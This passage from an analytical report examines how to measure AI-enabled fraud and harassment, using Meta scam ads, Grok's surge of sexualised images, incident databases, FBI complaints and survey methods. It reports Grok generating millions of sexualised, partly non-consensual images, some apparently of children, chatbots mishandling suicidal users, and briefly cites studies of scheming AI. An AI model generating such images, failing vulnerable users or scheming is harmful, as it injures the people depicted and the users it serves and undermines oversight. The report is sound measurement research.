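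But nobody outside the platform can be sure that a private list is representative. The list may also not stay private, because the platform can see what people search for in its own library, which is how Meta learned the Japanese terms. Changing the terms regularly makes them harder to anticipate but makes months harder to compare. The monitor can run the old and new lists together for a month to see how much of any change comes from the terms. It can also publish each list after retiring it, so other researchers can check the work.

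Independent archives preserve evidence that a monitor has already found. If the monitor saves 200 advertisements on Monday and checks them again on Friday, it can count how many have vanished, whereas a new search would show only those that remain. But the archive won't contain advertisements that Meta deleted before anyone saved them, and it can't show whether an advertisement vanished because of a general crackdown or because a regulator had searched for it.

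Test accounts bypass the library by recording what a platform shows to ordinary users. Their value depends heavily on whom they imitate. If one in 10,000 users sees a particular scam advertisement, 50 independent test accounts have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰). If the fraudster is targeting retired men interested in investing, and one in 100 of them sees the advertisement, 50 accounts imitating such men have about a 39 per cent chance. However, fake accounts usually breach a platform's rules, and the platform may recognise and remove them. Volunteers can share what appears in their own feeds without deceiving anyone, but they may differ from the people fraudsters target.

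Monitors can also compare sources whose interests conflict. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam advertisements breached the Digital Services Act. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the Commission had found millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of views in the EU. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million advertisements in the past year. These figures are compatible, since Meta could remove that many advertisements and still show millions of others. Meta's figure is also only a limited admission, because a large number of removals makes its enforcement look vigorous.

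Meta's and the European Commission's accounts of the trend are harder to reconcile. Meta told Reuters that user reports of scams had halved, while the Commission said that the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual risk assessments (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). Neither is a count of advertisements. Users may report less because they see fewer scams, or because they have given up on reporting.

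Taiwan's digital ministry said that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96 per cent, whereas Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by at most 29 per cent in the places that required it. The ministry has a reason to show that its law works, and Meta has a reason to play down a measure it has resisted. But the figures cover different advertisements and periods, so the true effect need not lie between them. Both sides accept that verification reduces scams. Meta's staff wrote this in internal documents while the company was resisting verification, which makes the admission more convincing than a press release would be.

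Parties with opposing interests can still rely on the same evidence. When the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, he cited Reuters, so the lawsuit did not independently confirm its report. Rhode Island sued in October 2026, alleging that Meta profited from scam advertisements and helped to create them (Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). A monitor would need to trace the evidence behind that complaint before counting it as a separate source.

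A source with no stake in a dispute is often more useful than two sources on opposite sides of it. Sims and her ex-boyfriend contradicted each other, and by her account the phone company's records showed that the messages were not real. A monitor has no right to demand such records, and the public knows about these only because Sims chose to talk about them.

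## What counts of public reports can say about frequency

Even if every report in a monitor's collection is genuine and nobody has tampered with the record, the monitor can't say how common AI-enabled fraud or harassment is unless it knows what share of cases becomes public, or at least knows that the share is stable (premise 6). This condition fails for most kinds of misuse, but it nearly held for 11 days around New Year 2026, when the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people that anyone on X could see.

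### A known total and a random sample

According to The Independent, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter real photographs with Grok. Users sent requests to Grok's public account, many of them to undress women and children, and the account posted the results. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count Grok's images. They found more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

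The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over the 11 days. It judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaling these counts up to the full total gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

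Since the sample was random, anyone can calculate how far chance might have thrown these estimates off. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a share of 65 per cent, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise, ranging from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it depends on only 101 images.

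### Errors that a bigger sample would not fix

The margin accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, not for images that CCDH misclassified. Such mistakes matter far more for the rare category than for the common one. If reviewers wrongly judged one in 400 of the images without a child to show one, about 50 of the 101 cases would be false, and the true total would be under 12,000. The same error rate would add only about 18 images to the 12,995. A sample ten times as large would narrow the range for children but would not reduce this error rate.

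Definitions matter even more. Conger and colleagues at the Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, 26 times as many as CCDH, and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images. That is 1.2 million below CCDH's estimate, a gap about 40 times CCDH's margin of error. But the Times counted only images of women, and its estimate was deliberately conservative. The Independent reported that CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, so the two counts largely agree about the images that both included.

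Other researchers chose other definitions. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, counted people in "minimal attire" in 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Another researcher, Oh, calculated a higher share than anyone else, according to TechSpot.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
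| Bouchaud | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Oh | Sexualised images | 85% |

Bouchaud also found that 2 per cent of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's share for children. The two samples cover different days, but the age cut-off probably matters too, because it is hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture that a chatbot has altered.

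None of these shares measures consent. CCDH's definition included anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear, so it would cover the picture Elon Musk shared of himself in a bikini on 31 December. An image alone doesn't show whether the person in it asked for it, or even whether that person exists. The requests can help, and Bouchaud collected 50,000 public mentions of Grok. But a request to put "her" in a bikini seldom shows whether she agreed. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless calls all three million images non-consensual.

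Indicator reported that Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, tried to count non-consensual images and found roughly one a minute among those it observed on 31 December. CCDH's estimate works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks used a stricter definition, but that explains only part of the difference, because it also looked at a limited stream of images on the first day of the surge. Nobody outside X can say how much of the difference is due to the definition.

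Grok also had a separate app and a website, where users could generate sexual images in private. X's restrictions in January covered neither. The Internet Watch Foundation reported that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, but no outsider could draw a random sample of its output. CCDH's estimate of three million therefore covers only Grok on X, and the total for Grok is unknown.

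Even on X, the count depended on how soon monitors collected the images. CCDH told South West Londoner that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). A monitor that started collecting that day might have estimated fewer than 7,000 such images instead of 23,000.

The number of images also does not show how many victims there are. Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 per person. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for Grok, so its three million images could show three million people once each or a much smaller group many times.

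### From a harm to a database entry

Most monitors have a few hundred news stories about an unknown number of cases, and no public account like Grok's to sample from. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass to be entered in an incident database.

When a man pays bail money to a caller with his son's cloned voice, the case enters an incident database only if six conditions are met. He has to discover that he was cheated (detection) and realise that AI played a part (attribution). A record of the call has to exist and survive (recording) and reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist (disclosure). The database then has to pick up the report (capture), and its definition of an incident has to cover what happened (scope).

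The share of cases that surfaces, *s*, is the product of the pass rates at these six filters, so small changes in those rates can produce a large change in the count. If twice as many victims recognise AI and the database captures 50% more reports, the count triples even though the amount of fraud is the same. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced English speakers to pass the filters more often than other harm. An executive who wired millions to a deepfaked colleague would therefore be more likely to appear in the count than a pensioner who lost $400.

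A count can also rise because more people are using AI. Mengesha and colleagues want monitors to estimate exposure, meaning the number of people, uses or contacts in which the harm could have occurred. If *E* is exposure and *h* is the harm per unit of exposure, the number of reported cases is:

*C* = *s* × *E* × *h*

Self-driving cars show why this separation is useful. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and these reports nearly doubled from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove more than three times as far in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Someone who looked only at the count would think the cars were getting more dangerous.

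### Twelve entries and four million conversations

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. Such responses are malfunctions rather than misuse, but people who monitor fraud face the same counting problem.

Mengesha and colleagues used an AI model to search the AI Incident Database and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people and three were safety tests. The other three were broad stories, such as one about the number of ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal thinking. The model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, almost all of them from two of the broad stories. The OECD's monitor produced 77 matches for the same year. After they removed duplicates and broad stories, three incidents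 remained.

Mengesha and colleagues then tried to estimate the true number of harmful conversations without using incident reports. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models responded badly. They combined these figures with estimates of chatbot use, assumed that other companies' users and models were similar, and arrived at about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025.

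So the answer for one year was 3, 12, between 10,014 and 110,025, or 4 million, depending on what one counted. The largest figure is probably closest to the truth, but outsiders could estimate it only because OpenAI chose to publish statistics from its own logs.

The estimated trend is slightly more reliable than the estimated total. By the same method, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations of this kind rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but each exposure is less harmful. They gave this conclusion a weight of only 59 per cent after allowing for errors of a factor of two in their harm estimates and 1.5 in their exposure estimates.

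Mengesha and colleagues judged the trend in deepfake investment scams unclassifiable. The AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries for 2025, and the model's estimate of the number of victims they represented ranged from 23 to 970,166. Exposure was just as uncertain, because fraudsters don't disclose how many people they approach and hardly anyone reports a failed scam. The researchers could count American internet users, but that number has barely changed since 2023, while the number of deepfake advertisements each user sees may have multiplied. Calling the trend unclassifiable is more useful to a regulator than graphing the 21 entries as if they showed a reliable trend.

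### Counts that follow the search

Atherton's searches of local news also affect the AI Incident Database's totals. Between February and April 2026, while he was searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans, the database added 109 entries, including 22 about scams and similar consumer fraud and 11 about synthetic sexual abuse or sexualised harassment.

Nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, so the category would have had 13 entries without these Balkan cases. They include a "miracle" cream that a fake Albanian doctor endorsed on Facebook and a 2023 video that misused the identity of the footballer Luka Modrić. At least eight of the nine were from 2023 to 2025.

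Plotting scams by date of entry would show a burst of Balkan health fraud in spring 2026 that never happened. Plotting them by incident date avoids this error but creates another, because the totals for 2023 and 2024 keep growing as editors find old cases, while recent months always look incomplete. The next three months added 27 scams, five more than the previous batch. A single regional search had contributed nine scams to the earlier batch, so a difference of five can't show that scams were becoming more common.

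Larger increases in reports are harder to dismiss. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, have increased eightfold since 2022. Some of that growth probably reflects more misuse, since convincing voice clones and deepfakes became much cheaper to make over the same period. But Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny partly caused the overall rise, and nobody has measured how much it contributed.

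### Shares of the news

In spring 2026 the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with the AI Incident Database's 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that the OECD's software groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a newspaper that returns to a story a week later may create a second entry. By late November the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards. Recent hazards included a bank's forecast of job losses and a warning from the Pope about military AI.

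Claims about frequency can become entries, like the studies of scheming AI systems. For example, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) records a news report that the volume of deepfakes had grown by nearly 900 per cent.

The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) partly avoids these problems by measuring shares of coverage instead of totals. If journalists double their coverage of every AI harm, the shares stay the same. The paper sorts the monitor's news coverage into 14 themes, including synthetic media and child safety, and finds that some themes' shares are growing, some are shrinking, and others rise and fall.

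However, a theme's share of coverage can fall while the harm grows. Suppose synthetic media accounts for 100 of 1,000 stories one year and 150 of 2,000 the next. Its share falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent even though the number of stories has risen by half. According to the monitor's home page, AI incidents have received more media attention lately but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Their share could have fallen because AI is causing less harm, or because newspapers are running more stories about other AI topics, such as chip shares. The working paper is good evidence of what journalists pay attention to but much weaker evidence of what is happening to victims.

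### What the FBI's complainants noticed

Complaints to the police are counted whether or not journalists report on them. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), analysts added the label "AI-related" to complaints in ordinary categories such as investment fraud. The label covers the 22,364 complaints, about 2 per cent of the total, in which the complainant mentioned AI.

The label therefore depends on how noticeable AI was. Judging by the losses that PPC Land lists, this varies greatly by type of fraud.

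| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | 0.9% |

The sevenfold difference between these shares is more likely to reflect how easily victims can recognise AI than how often fraudsters use it. A victim of investment fraud may later learn that a video of a celebrity was fake, whereas an email from a supposed chief executive gives little sign of who or what wrote it. About 1.6 per cent of complainants aged 60 or over mentioned AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of everyone else. This could be because fraudsters use AI less against older people, or because older people are less likely to recognise it.

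The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of this difference arises because investment fraud, which is unusually costly, makes up a large share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment complaints alone, those that mentioned AI had average losses of about $145,000, compared with $118,000 overall. For all other types of complaint, the averages were about $14,500 and $13,100.

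The FBI argued that the low share of investment losses reported as involving AI demonstrates that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. This may well be true, but the low share can't demonstrate it, because the share would also be low if the fraudsters in the other cases hadn't used AI.

The bureau didn't track AI-related complaints in 2024, so there is no earlier year for comparison.

Some organisations multiply reported losses to allow for victims who never report. The Consumer Federation of America puts true losses at about seven times those reported to the FBI, which gives $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues cite research that about 4.8 per cent of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. That implies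 a multiplier of about 21, which would turn the $893 million in reported AI-related losses into nearly $19 billion.

Neither multiplier was designed for AI-enabled fraud. The 4.8 per cent comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017, and it counts victims rather than the money they lost. People who lose $100,000 are presumably more likely to complain than people who lose $50, so a multiplier of 20 is probably too high for losses. Both multipliers also leave out people who complained to the FBI without knowing that AI was involved.

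### Asking a sample of the public

The ten-country survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could reach victims who had told nobody. About 350 of its roughly 16,000 respondents (2.2 per cent) said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points.

As with Grok's images of children, mistakes could distort the estimate more than chance. If one respondent in 100 misunderstood the question and reported, perhaps, a real photograph that an ex-partner had leaked, almost half of the 350 would be false cases. Victims who don't know about the images, or won't disclose them even in a survey, would make the estimate too low. Mengesha and colleagues still recommend surveys for harms common enough to detect this way, and give sexual deepfakes as an example.

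Surveys work less well for cloned voices than for fabricated nudes. The victim of a fabricated nude usually knows that she never posed for it, but someone who gets a scam call often can't tell a cloned voice from an impressionist. A survey could establish how many people received a call from someone posing as a relative, and how many paid. Estimating how many of the callers used AI would require separate evidence, such as a set of recorded calls.

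Measuring rare harms also requires very large surveys. If one adult in 5,000 lost money to a cloned voice last year, a survey of 16,000 adults would find about three victims on average. Finding six the following year would not show that the crime had doubled, since chance could easily produce that difference.

### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A monitor can do something similar with two lists of incidents.

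Suppose a newspaper archive contains 60 AI-enabled frauds and a consumer group's records contain 50, with 30 on both lists. The archive has 30 of the group's 50 cases, or 60 per cent. If it also has 60 per cent of all cases, there must be 100:

*N* = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different cases, so the estimate implies that 20 are missing from both.

This works only if a case's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. If the consumer group gets half its cases from the newspaper, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor have this problem, because both rely mainly on news and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, probably draw on many of the same sources. Matching errors can distort the estimate in either direction. If ten of the 30 shared cases are missed, perhaps because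 one list names the victim and the other gives only the town, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

Even with independent lists and perfect matching, the method can't count cases that had no chance of being on either list. Suppose another 900 victims told neither a journalist nor the consumer group, out of shame or because they never realised they had been cheated. The lists would still contain 60 and 50 cases, with 30 in common, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 1,000. The method therefore estimates only the number of frauds that might have become public. These may be most of the frauds that use deepfake advertisements, but they are probably a small minority of those that use cloned-voice calls.

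### Grok's share of 821 deepfake incidents

In August 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, published a tally of 821 deepfake incidents from the first half of the year, based on 1,760 news reports. *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, an article in Tom's Guide, says Grok was linked to 87 per cent of them.

That percentage refers to files, not incidents. Riverfront Times describes it as Grok's share of the synthetic files that researchers could trace to a specific tool, and gives a total of about 3.46 million files. CCDH's three million Grok images are about 87 per cent of that total, so nearly all of Grok's share seems to come from the January episode, which an incident database might record as a single entry. Grok could therefore account for 87 per cent of the files but well under 1 per cent of the 821 incidents.

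The 87 per cent figure probably also overstates Grok's share of files, because images from Grok's own account are so easy to attribute. If a fraudster makes 10,000 fake endorsements with an open-weight model and publishes them without a label, the calculation excludes them. If another 3 million files had come from unidentified tools other than Grok, Grok's share would be about 46 per cent. Some unidentified files could be Grok's too, including those from its app, but most of the missing files probably came from tools that don't label their output.

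Booth reports that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023. Atherton explained to him that journalists who cover a scam on Facebook will name Meta but often don't know which tool made the video. So a ranking of AI systems by number of incidents in news reports will tend to put the most traceable systems at the top.

The total of 821 depends just as much on the counting method. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that IdentifAI, another detection company, identified 3,165 deepfake incidents in March 2026. That is about 23 times Resemble's monthly average, so the two companies must mean different things by "incident". Williams (2026), in *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents*, reports that in IdentifAI's data X accounted for 51.2 per cent of the spread and the United States for 46.9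 per cent of incidents. Those figures could reflect either where deepfakes circulate or where the company could most easily look for them.

A journalist could use Resemble AI's data to write that deepfakes were doubling, stable or in steep decline. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* counted 1,567 unique incidents in 2025. If the second half of 2026 matched the first, the total for the year would be 1,642, a rise of 5 per cent. At one point, Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* showed reported incidents up 105 per cent over 365 days, down 13 per cent over 30 days and down 58 per cent over seven days. The database also includes incidents involving AI agents, so its yearly figure isn't directly comparable with the reports' figures.

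### When a rising count is good evidence

A single verified case shows that a kind of misuse exists, and a list of verified cases gives a minimum count. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound, because so many others go unreported. This is fair for AI harms as a whole, but a lower bound for AI-enabled fraud needs more care, since a database may include frauds in which nobody has shown that AI was used. Atherton's list describes many videos as "purportedly" AI-generated, and a cautious monitor would count only those with evidence that AI was used.

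The case for a trend is strongest when it holds even under the worst plausible assumption about what was missed. The rise in sexualised images from Grok meets that standard. Nobody counted how many of Grok's 311,762 images from the nine days before the surge were sexualised, but even if all of them were, the Times's conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images for the next nine days would be nearly a sixfold increase.

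A monitor can apply the same reasoning to an ordinary count. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the counts in two periods, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of cases that surfaced, the true change is:

*N*₂ ÷ *N*₁ = (*C*₂ ÷ *C*₁) × (*s*₁ ÷ *s*₂)

The monitor may not know *s*₂, but it can't be more than 1 because it is a share of all cases. The true number must therefore have grown by a factor of at least (*C*₂ ÷ *C*₁) × *s*₁. Suppose a monitor has good evidence that it was finding 40 per cent of deepfake investment advertisements in a country, and its count then rises fivefold. The number of advertisements must have at least doubled (5 × 0.4 = 2), even if the monitor now finds all of them.

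If only one in 1,000 cloned-voice calls became public, a hundredfold rise in the count would not prove that there were more calls, because the share becoming public could have risen to one in ten. A second count for comparison can help. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' cases of apparent scheming grew much faster than the pool of posts that passed their first screen, which makes a general increase in discussion a less likely explanation. A fraud monitor could compare reports of cloned voices with reports of other telephone scams in the same newspapers. If both doubled, the newspapers might be covering more fraud. If only the reports of cloned voices doubled, the monitor would still have to work out whether more callers were using AI or more victims had learned to suspect it.
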